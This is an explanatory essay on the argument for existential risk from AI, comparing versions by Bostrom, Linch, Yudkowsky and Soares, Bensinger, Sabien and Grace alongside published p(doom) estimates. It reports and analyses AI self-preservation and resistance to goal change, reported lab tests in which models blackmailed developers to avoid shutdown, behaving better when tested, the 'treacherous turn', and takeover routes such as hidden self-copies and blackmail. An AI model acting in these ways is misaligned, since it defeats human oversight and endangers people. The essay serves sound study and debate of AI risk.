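# Is the argument for AI risk simple, and why does it persuade some people and not others?

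## What the argument says and what "simple" can mean

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction, or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its own future. Computer scientists have discussed it on and off since the early 1950s, but it drew wide public notice only much later. In May 2023, many of the best-known AI scientists signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Field, 2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*).

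The case for taking the risk seriously exists in book-length versions and in very short ones. The short argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI systems will surpass human beings.
2. Some of those systems will pursue goals.
3. Nobody can make sure that the goals are the right ones.
4. So it could end very badly.

Some researchers think those four lines are nearly all that anyone needs. Others, with the same training and often the same employers, think the lines hide the difficult part or are wrong.

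### The terms

Superhuman AI means AI that is better than the best humans at almost all economically and militarily relevant tasks. Field instead surveyed AI experts about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research, whatever else it can or cannot do. A system could meet that definition and still be very bad at commanding a fleet, so two people who give different odds of disaster may be thinking of different kinds of AI.

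An agent is a system that pursues goals by planning and acting, unlike a translation program, which only answers when asked. For example, an agent that books flights might make a booking, check whether it went through, and try another airline if it did not.

Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or humanity intend, and misalignment is the failure to do this. Developers may want something different from the rest of humanity. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, which sets out the arguments premise by premise, includes one in which AI is a risk even though it does exactly what its owners wish. A utilitarian and a Christian can work together against poverty today, but if either gets enough power, the world they build may look like a catastrophe to the other.

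In the same list, AI Impacts uses "existential" for extinction and for any other outcome that drastically limits human influence over the long-run future. That would include a world in which everyone is alive and well fed but no human decision matters any more.

Two further terms, both from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, supply most of the reasoning that leads from "it will have goals" to "it could end very badly". In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) frames the orthogonality thesis as the claim that a highly intelligent system could have almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A system could have a great deal of that skill and no goal except to count the grains of sand on a beach. A natural objection is that anything so clever would see that counting sand is pointless. Bostrom answers with a character from Derek Parfit,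 a man who plans carefully for his future comfort but is indifferent to any pain that will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be a superb planner, and the thesis requires only that kind of skill.

The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. Bostrom allows some exceptions even to that, since a mind with an urgent wish to be stupid, for example, would not stay intelligent for long. Quillette (2024), in an outline of his reasoning, overstates the thesis by explaining "orthogonal to" human goals as "at variance with" them, when orthogonal means independent. If the thesis is right, we can't assume that intelligence brings good goals with it, but we still don't know how likely bad goals are. Bostrom needs a further argument to show that. The Oxford Martin School quotes him as seeing "no reason to think that by default"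 intelligent machines would have human-friendly goals, but that doesn't give us a reason to think their goals would be hostile.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different goals give an agent the same sub-goals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. For example, an agent with a goal that reaches into the future is more likely to achieve it if the agent is still running later and can take further actions. It therefore has a reason to keep running, even if its designers gave it no interest in its own survival. Bostrom applies the same reasoning to the goal itself. If an agent's goal changes, it is less likely to achieve the original one, so it has a reason to resist the change.

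Bostrom credits the idea to Stephen Omohundro, who in 2008 wrote of "basic drives" in advanced AI systems, but he dislikes the word "drive". People file their tax returns because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of nearly everything else they want, not because they have a drive to file them. Bostrom also hedges the thesis. He says many agents are "likely" to pursue these sub-goals across a wide range of goals and situations, and he names exceptions, such as an agent that rewrites its own goals so that others can trust its promises.

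### Earlier versions

Short versions of the argument are about as old as the computer. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio programme, Alan Turing (1951) expected machines at some stage to "take control". *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline of early ideas on the subject, lists the talk as a warning of a possibly rapid machine takeover. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960) wrote about machines too fast for anyone to stop, and wanted people to be certain that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) reasoned that a machine cleverer than any human could design still better machines, so it would be the last invention people need make, provided it was "docile enough to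 tell us how to keep it under control". *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014), which brought the argument to a wide readership, compared humanity's position to that of the gorillas, whose fate "now depends more on us humans than on the gorillas themselves".

These four arguments differ in substance. The danger Wiener describes does not require a machine that outthinks people. His example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which can bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. Good's argument, unlike Wiener's, requires a machine that improves on its own design. Good did not draw a gloomy lesson from this, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

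### Four senses of "simple"

Someone who calls the argument simple may mean that it is quick to state or that it has few premises. They may also mean that most people would grant each premise without special training, or that the conclusion would still stand if some particular guess about the technology turned out wrong. People often shift from one of these meanings to another, but an argument can be simple in one sense and not in another.

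Suppose a woman has to make eight connections to reach a wedding by six o'clock. The argument that she will get there on time has eight premises: the taxi comes, the first train is on time, the ferry sails, and so on. Each premise is ordinary, but it takes a while to go through them all, and the conclusion is false if any one of them is false. If each connection independently has a 90% chance of working, her chance of arriving on time is 0.9 to the eighth power, or about 43%. So an argument made entirely of reasonable claims can have a conclusion that is more likely to be false than true. The opposite claim, that at least one connection will fail, fits in one sentence, has a probability of about 57%, and is true no matter which connection fails.

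The case for AI catastrophe may resemble the claim that someone will arrive, which requires everything to go right, or the claim that something will go wrong, which requires only one failure. Which one it resembles is a crux, meaning a question whose answer would change a person's view of the main dispute.

The argument is clearly simple in the first sense, because it is quick to state. Bostrom gives a shorter version than most in the interview *Letter from Utopia*, where he says that machines that become superintelligent "could be very powerful, they could be risky". But shortening the argument can remove something essential. An article in Gizmodo quotes Good's famous sentence only as far as the last invention that man need ever make, which leaves out the condition that the machine be docile. Without that condition, the sentence is no longer a warning. The novelist Vernor Vinge kept the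 condition when he quoted Good in an essay on the website The Decoder, and complained that even Good "does not pursue its most disturbing consequences".

The number of premises depends on who presents the argument. AI Impacts gives three for what it calls competent malign agents: developers will very likely build some advanced systems to pursue goals, those goals may tend to be bad, and the systems will likely have the power to achieve them against human wishes. Quillette's outline of *Superintelligence* has seven steps, including the claims that the "intelligence explosion" will be rapid and that the first superintelligence will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. AI Impacts' third premise is broad enough to cover the extra steps, but AI Impacts has not refuted them or shown that they are unnecessary. A reader who asks how the systems would gain so much power will soon return to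 Quillette's steps.

Whether the premises are ordinary is harder to settle. The gorilla comparison sounds ordinary. AI Impacts spells it out as the second species argument: humans dominate other animals mainly because of their superior cognitive abilities, AI will replace humans as the "species" with the best cognitive abilities, and so humans will lose control of the future. AI Impacts also records the objections that insects are everywhere without being clever, and that a calculator is better at arithmetic than any person but dominates nobody. Although "cognitive abilities" is an everyday phrase, the claim that such abilities in general confer dominance is much less ordinary.

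At one point the longer case conflicts with people's experience of automation so far, which may well be that better systems have fewer accidents. Bostrom grants this in the extract from his book published as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, but proposes that the pattern could reverse: "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous". He calls this reversal the treacherous turn. A weak system with the wrong goals behaves well because that is the best way it has to achieve them, until it is strong enough to have a better one. In his example, a system whose goal is to make its sponsor happy gives useful answers and earns money until it can put electrodes into the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. The story is coherent, but accepting it means giving little weight to a good safety record, and someone can balk at that without having misunderstood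 a simple argument.

Instrumental convergence makes the argument less sensitive to changes of detail, because the exact goal matters less. The sand-counter and the sponsor-pleaser would both have reason to avoid being switched off. The argument is also helped by having several routes to the same conclusion. AI Impacts lists eleven arguments, some of which don't require misaligned goals. For example, change might come too fast for human safety efforts to keep up, or lone individuals might be able to carry out huge destructive projects without anyone's cooperation. But these routes are not independent in the way that eight connections might be, because nearly all of them require AI to become very powerful. AI Impacts also notes that the argument about lone individuals identifies an effect without showing how large it is.

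Much of the argument's robustness also comes from the wording of its conclusion. "It could end very badly" stays true under almost any change to the premises, because a chance of one in a thousand is enough. "It will probably end very badly" is much easier to undermine. So a concerned person, who gives an AI catastrophe a substantial probability, and a sceptical person, who gives it a very small one, can both accept all four lines of the short argument.

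### The spread of stated probabilities

People in the field call this number p(doom). The extreme estimates prompted Field's survey. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, put it at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for the work behind modern AI, put it at "effectively zero". Two Axios articles of 9 September 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all* and *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, give more recent figures. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives an older and higher one from Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and later won a Nobel Prize.

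| Person | Stated probability | Of what | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99%; later report 99.99% | Existential catastrophe | Field, 2025; Axios, September 2026 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | More than 50% | "The existential threat" | If Anyone Builds It, statement of 2024 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | Human extinction | Axios, September 2026 |
| Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Axios, statement of 2025 |
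| Elon Musk | About 20% | "Doom", not further defined | Axios, September 2026 |
| Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic | Over 10% | Human extinction within a decade | Axios, September 2026 |
| Yann LeCun | "Effectively zero"; "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | Existential catastrophe | Field, 2025; Axios, September 2026 |

Not all the rows measure the same thing. PauseAI, a campaign group, warns in its *List of p(doom) values* that people use different definitions and often name no time horizon. For example, Hubinger's 10% covers extinction in ten years, while Amodei's 25% covers any very bad outcome at any date. Some people give a condition instead of a number. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, expects permanent loss of control if companies build superintelligence "without more robust alignment", which leaves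 open whether they will. Hinton gives two figures that differ by a factor of three. The higher is his own judgement, and the lower allows for colleagues who disagree with him. He has also said that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess".

Vague definitions may well explain the gap between 10% and 25%, but they cannot explain the gap between Yampolskiy and LeCun. If LeCun's estimate is 1%, which is surely too high, his odds are 1 to 99 and Yampolskiy's are 99 to 1, a difference of 99 × 99, or about 9,800 times. A person's prior is the probability they give a claim before hearing the argument or evidence in question. By Bayes' rule, their odds after hearing an argument equal their prior odds multiplied by a factor for the argument's strength. If both men give the argument the same strength, their prior odds must already have differed by a factor of 9,800. Otherwise,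 they disagree about how strong the argument is. If the matter were simple in all four senses, nobody would expect a gap that large in either their priors or their weighing of a four-line argument.

People hold four competing views of the short argument. Some, including the writer Linch Zhang, who puts the case in four steps, think it is simple and strong as it stands. Others think the danger may be real, but that the short version leaves out the difficult steps and that whether the argument succeeds depends on them. A third group thinks the argument is mistaken, because a premise is false or because it rests on a confused idea of intelligence or goals. Some critics think that, whatever its merits, the argument distracts from harms AI is already causing.

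## The view that the argument is simple and strong

In *The case for AI catastrophe, in four steps*, Linch (2026) gives what he calls the simplest argument he knows of. He uses the steps of the short argument and adds that the world's largest technology companies are building these systems on purpose. He defends each step separately, and the evidence is better for some steps than for others.

### Linch's four steps

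Linch first claims that AI will become superhuman. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta AI have all said that they are trying to build human-level or superhuman AI, and he thinks they will probably succeed if nobody stops them. He cites the speed of recent progress and the record of forecasters who expected less. In 1997, experts thought superhuman Go was a hundred years away, but it took about twenty. In a 2022 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to be able to write simple Python functions by 2027. One reader objected that GitHub's Copilot could already do this in 2021. If so, the forecast was out of date when it was made, a worse error than Linch claimed, unless the researchers had a harder task in mind.

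Forecasters have also overestimated how fast AI would progress. *The best way so far to explain AI risk*, an extract from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), says that the founders of the field set out in 1956 to build machines that would rival human intelligence. By the 1980s progress was so uneven that many researchers had dropped that goal as youthful enthusiasm. Linch says that superhuman AI could be 3 years away or 30. He thinks the basic case for AI risk is the same either way, though 30 years would give people much longer to learn how to control it.

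Linch next claims that many of these systems will pursue goals in the real world. Some already do to a degree. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, can carry out a programming project on its own. But his main argument is about incentives. An AI that gives excellent advice on running a factory is useful, but one that runs the factory is worth more, because it can handle the deliveries, redesign the layout, and hire and fire the workers. Armies have a similar incentive to prefer a drone that makes its own plans to one that waits for a slow human to approve each strike.

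People do have incentives to build agents, but they might get much of what they want from something less than a full agent. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* describes "weak pseudo-agents", which make an outcome more likely without searching for new ways to bring it about. One could consist of a huge number of fixed rules, such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north". Such a system might be good enough to move boxes around a warehouse, but it's hard to see how it would invent a better production process, which is part of what Linch's factory owner wants to buy.

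Linch then claims that nobody can specify what these systems will want or verify what they will do. Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing it line by line like ordinary software. They first feed a network of artificial neurons an enormous amount of text until it is very good at predicting the next word. If you ask the resulting "base model" for help with your taxes, it may swear at you, because people on the internet often answer that way. So developers then have the model play a helpful assistant in many situations and reinforce the responses they like.

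Linch grants that this "probably works…up to a point", because companies notice open defiance and correct it. He expects it to fail later, in part because systems increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and may behave better during the test. He also argues that systems that pursue goals more strongly will probably protect themselves and those goals, and that systems will meet situations unlike anything in their training. He cites laboratory tests in which models tried to blackmail developers to avoid being shut down. Those tests are good evidence that training can leave unwanted behaviour, but much weaker evidence about what goals a superhuman system would have.

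Linch's version depends mostly on this claim. If developers could give a system exactly the goals they chose, and check that they had succeeded, superhuman AI would be an extremely powerful tool. It would still be dangerous in the wrong hands, but Linch told a reader that he left that danger out because it would make the essay longer, and because the image of a bad AI boss taking over the world might overshadow everything else.

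The last step is that this can end very badly. Systems that are better than people at getting what they want will reshape the world to suit themselves, and they need not be evil or conscious to do so. They might kill people as a precaution, for example to stop anyone from building a rival system, or as a side effect, for example if their data centres ran more efficiently in a much colder world. Linch compares deaths of the second kind to those of bats in the first Gulf War, in which neither army had anything against bats.

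But it is unclear how different AI systems' goals have to be from ours for the argument to hold. Linch writes at one point of systems that want things "different enough" from what we want, and a few paragraphs later of things "slightly different". Slight differences can often be settled, as when a married couple want slightly different things from a house and still find one that suits them both. Ord gives a reason to think that small differences would matter more with AI, which is that the more a system can change the world, the further the world it creates will be from the one we want. That is plausible for a system that pursues its goals as far as possible, but less obvious for one that mostly wants what people want and stops when they object.

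Linch's conclusion also gets stronger over the course of the essay. The heading of the final step uses "can", but by the end he writes that the "default outcome" of sharing the world with far more capable beings is that people don't get what they want. He told a reader that he had deliberately dropped many of his usual signs of uncertainty because he thought the essay would be more pleasant to read without them. He may be right, but readers can't tell from his tone which steps he is surest of.

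Linch writes that "none of the individual premises here are exotic," and he thinks the conclusion feels wild mostly because the situation is wild. He is right that the first two steps aren't exotic, since company heads tell their investors much the same thing. The third is also fairly ordinary if it means only that developers can't yet fully specify or check a system's goals. But the last step requires the remaining error to be large enough, and the system powerful enough, to be fatal, and people have no everyday experience of that.

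### Versions that rest on a different premise

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. Lawfare quotes its central claim that if anyone builds artificial superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques", then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". Yudkowsky and Soares base their case on the claim that AI is "grown, not crafted". *Resources for Chapter 2*, on the book's companion website, explains that AI systems therefore violate many assumptions people usually make about human inventions.

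*Deadly by Default*, a primer by Duncan Sabien of MIRI's staff, has the clearest account of why growing a system is supposed to be so dangerous. Developers test systems, keep the ones that do well, and repeat, without a programmer ever typing in "give honest answers". But many different internal goals would produce the same good test results, and the developers intended only one of them. As an example of how far the result can differ from the test, Sabien points out that evolution selected human beings for reproduction, yet they invented condoms.

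An obvious reply is that people have bred dogs for thousands of years without understanding genetics, and most dogs are friendly. So ignorance of how a thing works inside doesn't by itself make its behaviour terrible. Yudkowsky and Soares must also claim that selection which works on weak systems stops working on very strong ones. Dog breeders could see how their dogs behaved in the conditions that mattered, and no dog was ever able to take control from people. This difference comes from the dogs' lack of power, and being "grown, not crafted" doesn't explain it.

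In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), Rob Bensinger tries to make the argument without relying on agents, by placing the danger in the task itself. He asks the reader to imagine drawing a plan at random, weighted by length, from all the plans that anyone could write down. All we know about the plan is that it would achieve some superhumanly ambitious goal, such as a fast-running computer emulation of a whole human brain. Bensinger thinks that pressing a button to carry out the plan would very probably kill everyone, because a plan that succeeds at something that hard usually has to build up abilities that are dangerous in themselves. Instrumental convergence also applies to plans, since those that gather resources and remove threats are more likely to succeed, and humans are both a resource and a threat.

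Bensinger's reasons support the claim that a successful plan drawn at random would very probably kill everyone, and this may well be true. But we need the probability for a successful plan produced by a trained AI system, which could be very different. His case therefore rests on another claim, that current methods will produce plans that are "more like" random draws than like the plans of a civilisation of brilliant humans. He concedes in a footnote that neither is a good approximation.

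Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares arguments of this sort to a popular creationist argument that almost none of the possible versions of a protein work, so a working one could not have been found by chance. The count may be right, but evolution doesn't pick proteins at random, and neither does training pick plans that way. Bensinger's best answer is that our trust in ambitious plans comes from experience with weak plans and human planners. A system trained to imitate people might still be nothing like a person inside, just as a good weather model is nothing like a cloud. This is a good reason to doubt that training makes the plans safe, but it doesn't show how likely a deadly plan is.

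A reader gave Bensinger a different objection. A hunter-gatherer who heard about modern airlines might conclude, mostly wrongly, that anything needing so much research and coordination would require enslaving huge numbers of people. Bensinger replied that the people who built the airlines had human values, so the example isn't evidence about planners without them. The reply seems right, but it makes the argument depend again on what AI systems will value, as Linch's argument mostly does.

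The comparison of humanity with gorillas, familiar from Bostrom, depends on a premise about power. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and the author of a leading AI textbook, calls it the gorilla problem. Ord makes the same comparison with chimpanzees and blackbirds, and thinks humanity should expect to lose its position to something more intelligent "without a very good plan to keep control".

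That qualification matters because gorillas had no plan. They didn't design human beings, train them, or test them before release. Ord agrees that the comparison alone isn't much cause for concern, and he concludes that the risk is serious only after adding that researchers are finding such plans far harder to develop than they expected. He also calls the whole case "clearly speculative", and more speculative than the case for any other major risk in his book.

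Critics of the gorilla comparison also point out that the world already contains powerful agents with goals most people don't share, such as large companies and hostile states, and that competition and deterrence mostly keep them in check. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, replying to critics of their paper *AI Survival Stories*, answer that deterrence requires some comparability of power. States deter one another because each fears the damage the others can do, but people might be unable to do much damage to a vastly more powerful AI system. This is a good answer if one system, or a group of cooperating systems, gets far ahead of everyone else. If there were many AI systems of similar strength, they might still deter one another, though that wouldn't necessarily protect people.

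In *The bone-simple case for AI X-risk*, Reardon argues that nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and climate change are all products of intelligence, and that AI will rapidly and enormously increase the supply of intelligence. Reardon concludes that anyone who thinks those three are existential risks should think the same of AI. This argument doesn't require AI to have goals of its own. Linch agreed with a reader that, for people with certain priors, it is simpler than his own version.

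Reardon's case depends on whether AI would help attackers more than defenders. Intelligence has produced vaccines as well as bioweapons, and more of it might help defence more. Reardon admits that there is "some reason" to expect this, but thinks that nobody can be confident of it. That uncertainty is enough to justify worry, but not to show that the danger is large. Someone who doubts that climate change could end civilisation also has no reason to accept the comparison between climate change and AI.

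These versions reach the same conclusion but emphasize different premises, so refuting one doesn't refute the others. People who hold the view take this as a sign of strength. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) complains that "there is no standard argument to respond to", and settles on Yudkowsky and Soares's book as the nearest thing to one. Both reactions are reasonable. Several independent arguments for a conclusion are better than one, but several of these versions depend on the same doubtful claim, that AI will end up with goals far enough from ours to be fatal.

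### Why they want it short

In a companion post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Linch (2026) complained that most introductions to AI risk "overcomplicate things" with unnecessary details and elaborate analogies, or with long answers to objections that only insiders would raise. Many also use insiders' jargon and sound like science fiction, which he thinks is unnecessary in 2026. He admitted that he hadn't fully avoided these faults himself, having aimed for 1,000 to 1,200 words and ended up with about 2,500.

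The blogger Dynomight has a more logical reason for wanting the argument short. *Y'all are over-complicating these AI-risk arguments* asks the reader to picture aliens with an IQ of 300 on their way to Earth. Anyone who isn't sure this would turn out fine already accepts some risk. In the discussion that followed, Dynomight said the aim was to find the scenario with the fewest assumptions. When someone suggested adding that AI could copy itself very quickly, Dynomight agreed that this would be more alarming, but worried that it would increase the "surface area of disagreement". A reader who denied that computers could multiply that fast might then reject the whole argument.

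Dynomight is right that every added assumption is another way for the argument to fail. But the shorter argument also supports a weaker conclusion. Dynomight believes the risk is large, but concedes that a large risk "definitely is not implied by the minimal argument". The alien analogy also didn't persuade every reader. One thought the aliens would probably be fine for two hundred years, by which time humans would have upgraded themselves to match. Another was glad that current AI is "a fancy guessing algorithm" rather than an alien.

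Sabien wanted to write something that a smart high-schooler could follow from start to finish, and the result is about 8,000 words long. Most of it answers objections, and each of the ten main points addresses at least one common reply, such as "we'll just stop before we build anything dangerous" or "we'll only listen to the AI if what it's telling us makes sense". Sabien answers the second by saying that a company that waits until it understands the advice will lose to one that doesn't. Sabien calls the problem "bowl-shaped" because nearly every proposed fix slides back towards disaster.

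Many of those fixes fail because of money. Sabien asks why developers don't slow down until they understand their systems, and answers "trillions of dollars and tons of influence". Those are current incentives, which governments could change, and Sabien hopes they will. So there is at least one way out, though a difficult one. Sabien also admits that none of the ten points has a "full, airtight argument" behind it in the text and refers doubters to the research papers, so the short version relies on those papers to persuade them.

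### The chess game and the many routes to disaster

People often ask how an AI system would defeat humanity, and writers worried about AI risk tend to reply that they can't say and don't need to. In *Resources for Introduction*, Yudkowsky and Soares make this part of their case under the heading "Hard Calls and Easy Calls." According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the easy call is that if people build superhuman AI, they lose control of it by default.

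Chess is the usual illustration. A club player who faces Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, can predict that she will lose even though she can't predict its moves. If she could predict them, she would play as well as it does. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* gives the program a rating of about 3700, against a human record of 2882. Under the Elo rating system, the ratio of two players' expected scores is 10 to the power of the rating gap divided by 400. The gap here is 818, so Stockfish's expected score would be about 111 times that of the highest-rated human player at his peak.

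The analogy shows that a person can be right about the outcome without knowing the path, so the objection "you can't tell me how it would happen" doesn't refute the argument. The Stockfish essay adds that the program can win without being better at everything. It misjudges some positions that a human can immediately see are drawn, but it still beats human players. An AI system with odd blind spots might beat humanity too.

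But we know that Stockfish wins from the huge number of games it has played, and no AI system has yet competed with humanity for control of the world. Chess players also start with equal armies, whereas people would start a conflict with AI holding the power stations, the factories and the guns. Skill can make up for some shortage of material, as when the program Komodo beat the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura after starting two pawns down. But a program with only a king can't checkmate anyone.

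Ord answers that an AI system could get people to use their power on its behalf. Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan used words to persuade millions of others to fight for them, rather than overpowering their enemies personally. An AI system could also hide copies of itself across the internet, steal money, and pay or blackmail people to act for it, and human criminals already do much of this. But each of those dictators could rely on a shared language, shared grievances, and followers who expected to benefit. Ord has shown that it's possible to gain power through words, but it's much harder to say how easily a machine could do so while people were watching for it.

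The need for experiments may also limit what intelligence can achieve. A reader told Bensinger that an AI system could propose thousands of new superconductors, but somebody would still have to make and test them. Bensinger accepted that this could slow progress, but he thought the delay would only be some months because there is a lot to learn from existing data. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* similarly concludes that limits to prediction are real but don't seem to restrict what AI could do very much in practice. That conclusion leaves open how quickly an AI system would develop such capabilities.

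Sabien puts the claim about contests more strongly: smarter opponents "simply do not lose to dumber opponents", provided that the gap is big enough. Beetles, for example, have never overthrown humanity. The condition makes the claim hard to deny, because if a smarter opponent did lose, one could say the gap wasn't big enough. The dispute is then about how big the gap between AI and humans will be and how suddenly it will open.

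People who hold this view also believe that many routes lead to extinction. In the analogy of the journey to the wedding, Bensinger thinks survival is the arrival, which requires every connection to work. He quotes Jack Rabuck, who had listened to a four-hour interview with Yudkowsky and thought the interviewer had this backwards, treating extinction as the outcome that required everything to go as predicted.

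Bensinger doesn't treat this as decisive, because a long list of requirements doesn't make failure likely if competent people are working through it. NASA launches rockets successfully although many things have to go right at once. He expects less competence with AI because, in the history of computer security, reliable software has almost always lagged far behind the unreliable kind. NASA also learned from rockets that blew up, but Sabien thinks that with superintelligence "we don't get a second shot".

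Aryeh Englander gave the most searching reply, in an exchange with Yudkowsky that Bensinger reprints. Englander accepted that uncertainty within Yudkowsky's model needn't lower the risk. But he argued that the model itself might be wrong, and that other informed people have models in which the risk is much lower. For example, suppose someone's own model gives a 99% chance of disaster and the rival models give 10%. To reach an overall figure of 95%, they have to be more than 95% confident in their own model, however many routes to disaster it contains.

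Yudkowsky answered with an analogy to a flying machine. If the machine has a basic flaw, recruiting more optimists won't make it fly, even if each has a different theory of why it should. That's true of the machine, but Englander was asking what a person should believe before the test flight. For someone who can't yet tell which theory is right, a sensible person's optimism is some evidence that it will fly. Yudkowsky's reply works only for someone who can see the flaw, and people disagree about whether anyone can.

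### Why rejection surprises them

Linch asks readers whether any of his points seems implausible and, if they are all true, whether that is comforting. He expects "most reasonable people" to be quite concerned, even if they quibble over details. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, also finds the basic case "compelling". He gives that as his general response to most of the arguments for not worrying.

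When people remain unconcerned, holders of this view mostly attribute it to something other than a good counterargument. Bensinger thinks the risks feel weird and abstract, and that researchers who do worry keep quiet because they "feel nervous about whether their private thoughts are in the Overton window", meaning the range of opinions that respectable people can voice. He says the core problem isn't that people "informedly disagree". Sabien blames films for the public's confidence. Most of the people Sabien has talked to about AI risk expect that a few survivors would band together and beat the machines. To explain why developers are unconcerned, Sabien cites Upton Sinclair's remark that it is hard to make a man understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it.

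Some of this is surely true of some people. But the point about salaries doesn't fit the top of the industry well. Money may explain why Dario Amodei keeps building at Anthropic, but his estimate of 25% shows that it hasn't stopped him from seeing the danger. And Bensinger's point about people who worry in silence doesn't explain why critics such as LeCun, who have heard the argument many times, reject it in public.

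Yudkowsky thinks that hearing from such critics should change nobody's mind, because every possible world, however doomed, contains "a chorus of people claiming we're not doomed". By Bayes' rule, he is right if informed people would dissent equally often whether or not the danger was real. But if the argument is as simple and strong as its supporters believe, informed people should find it harder to reject when it is sound than when it isn't. Their dissent is then at least some evidence that a step is missing or false.

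## The view that the short version leaves out the difficult steps

Some people who think the short argument is missing a step are worried about AI themselves. Katja Grace, who wrote *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* for AI Impacts in August 2022, calls existential risk from AI "a reasonable concern", but she doesn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely. People who hold this view accept that "it could end very badly", but object that the short argument leaves out the questions that determine whether the chance is 50% or 1%.

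### The gaps Grace finds

Grace divides the case into three steps: superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed, the outcomes they pursue will probably be about as bad for us as an empty universe, and systems with such goals will very likely take control of the future from humans. She finds gaps in all three steps, though she thinks some of the gaps may be fixable.

She objects to the first step because "goal-directed" can change its meaning partway through the argument. In the strict sense, a goal-directed system is a utility maximiser, which always does whatever it expects to score best on one fixed measure of how good the world is. A maximiser often has a reason to want control of nearly everything. If one person wants all things to be red and another wants all things to be cubes, they could agree on red cubes, but they are rivals if either project might fail for lack of energy.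 Companies, however, mainly want systems that get useful things done. A system could try to make Walmart profitable in much the way a good manager does, without considering whether to tamper with the customers' brains.

Grace thinks buyers have a reason to avoid maximisers, because if a slightly wrong goal makes a very powerful maximiser deadly, it should make a weaker one a nuisance. Employers already tend to prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. This incentive is real, but it covers only harm to the buyer, and Grace accepts that companies will probably build systems with more agency than is good for everyone else. One of her readers also pointed out that a system that behaves like the best possible investor will make more money than one that behaves like a human investor.

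Agents might turn themselves into maximisers to remove their own inconsistencies, but Grace gives an example where an attempted fix fails. She imagines an agent that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices a conflict over oranges and pears and decides to value them equally, but its preferences are still circular. There may be some pressure towards consistency, but to predict a disaster we would need to know how strong that pressure is and how much goal-directedness a disaster requires.

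Grace described a world in which this gap turned out to matter, where most customers wanted systems like GPT that only transform an input. Companies now sell agents such as Claude Code, so that part of her description looks less likely than it did in 2022. But an agent that finishes a programming project and stops is still far from being a maximiser.

The second step depends on how bad slightly wrong goals would be. Yudkowsky argued that human value is fragile. For example, if you left boredom out of a list of human values, the best future by that list might be one perfect moment repeated for ever. Grace replies that human faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose looks nothing like a typical face. A child drawing from memory may forget the nose, but image generators that learn from many photographs almost never do. A person who lists human values from memory may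 forget boredom, but a system that learns from examples will make different errors, which may well be smaller.

This is a good answer to the worry that AI systems won't learn what people value. It is a weaker answer to the worry that they will learn it and not care, just as a con artist can understand his victims' hopes without caring about them. Grace herself notes this exception, saying that training might accidentally produce a system that only pretends to have the intended goals and whose real goals could be almost anything. Another reader noted that values are also much harder to check than faces, since anyone can see when a face is missing a nose.

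Even a system with bad goals might not want to take over the world if its goals are short-term. For example, a chess player who cares only about winning her current timed game shouldn't use her time during it to raise money for better training. Grace observes that people have goals for years ahead but rarely for a hundred years ahead, so companies may have little reason to train systems with such long-term goals.

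On the third step, from intelligence to power, Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's advantage comes from what millions of other people discovered and built, which he can use because he has money, rights and a place in society. An AI system no cleverer than a human would need similar access before it could do much. A somewhat cleverer one still wouldn't match the work of a whole society. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even though John von Neumann, whom Grace calls mythically smart, worked on it.

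People could also keep AI systems poor. The systems might have no property or vote, and their wages would go to their owners. Grace adds that greater intelligence is only a modest advantage even among humans, since people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. She also argues that taking over the universe takes so much effort that it isn't worth considering for almost any human goal, even one it would in principle help with, such as finding romance.

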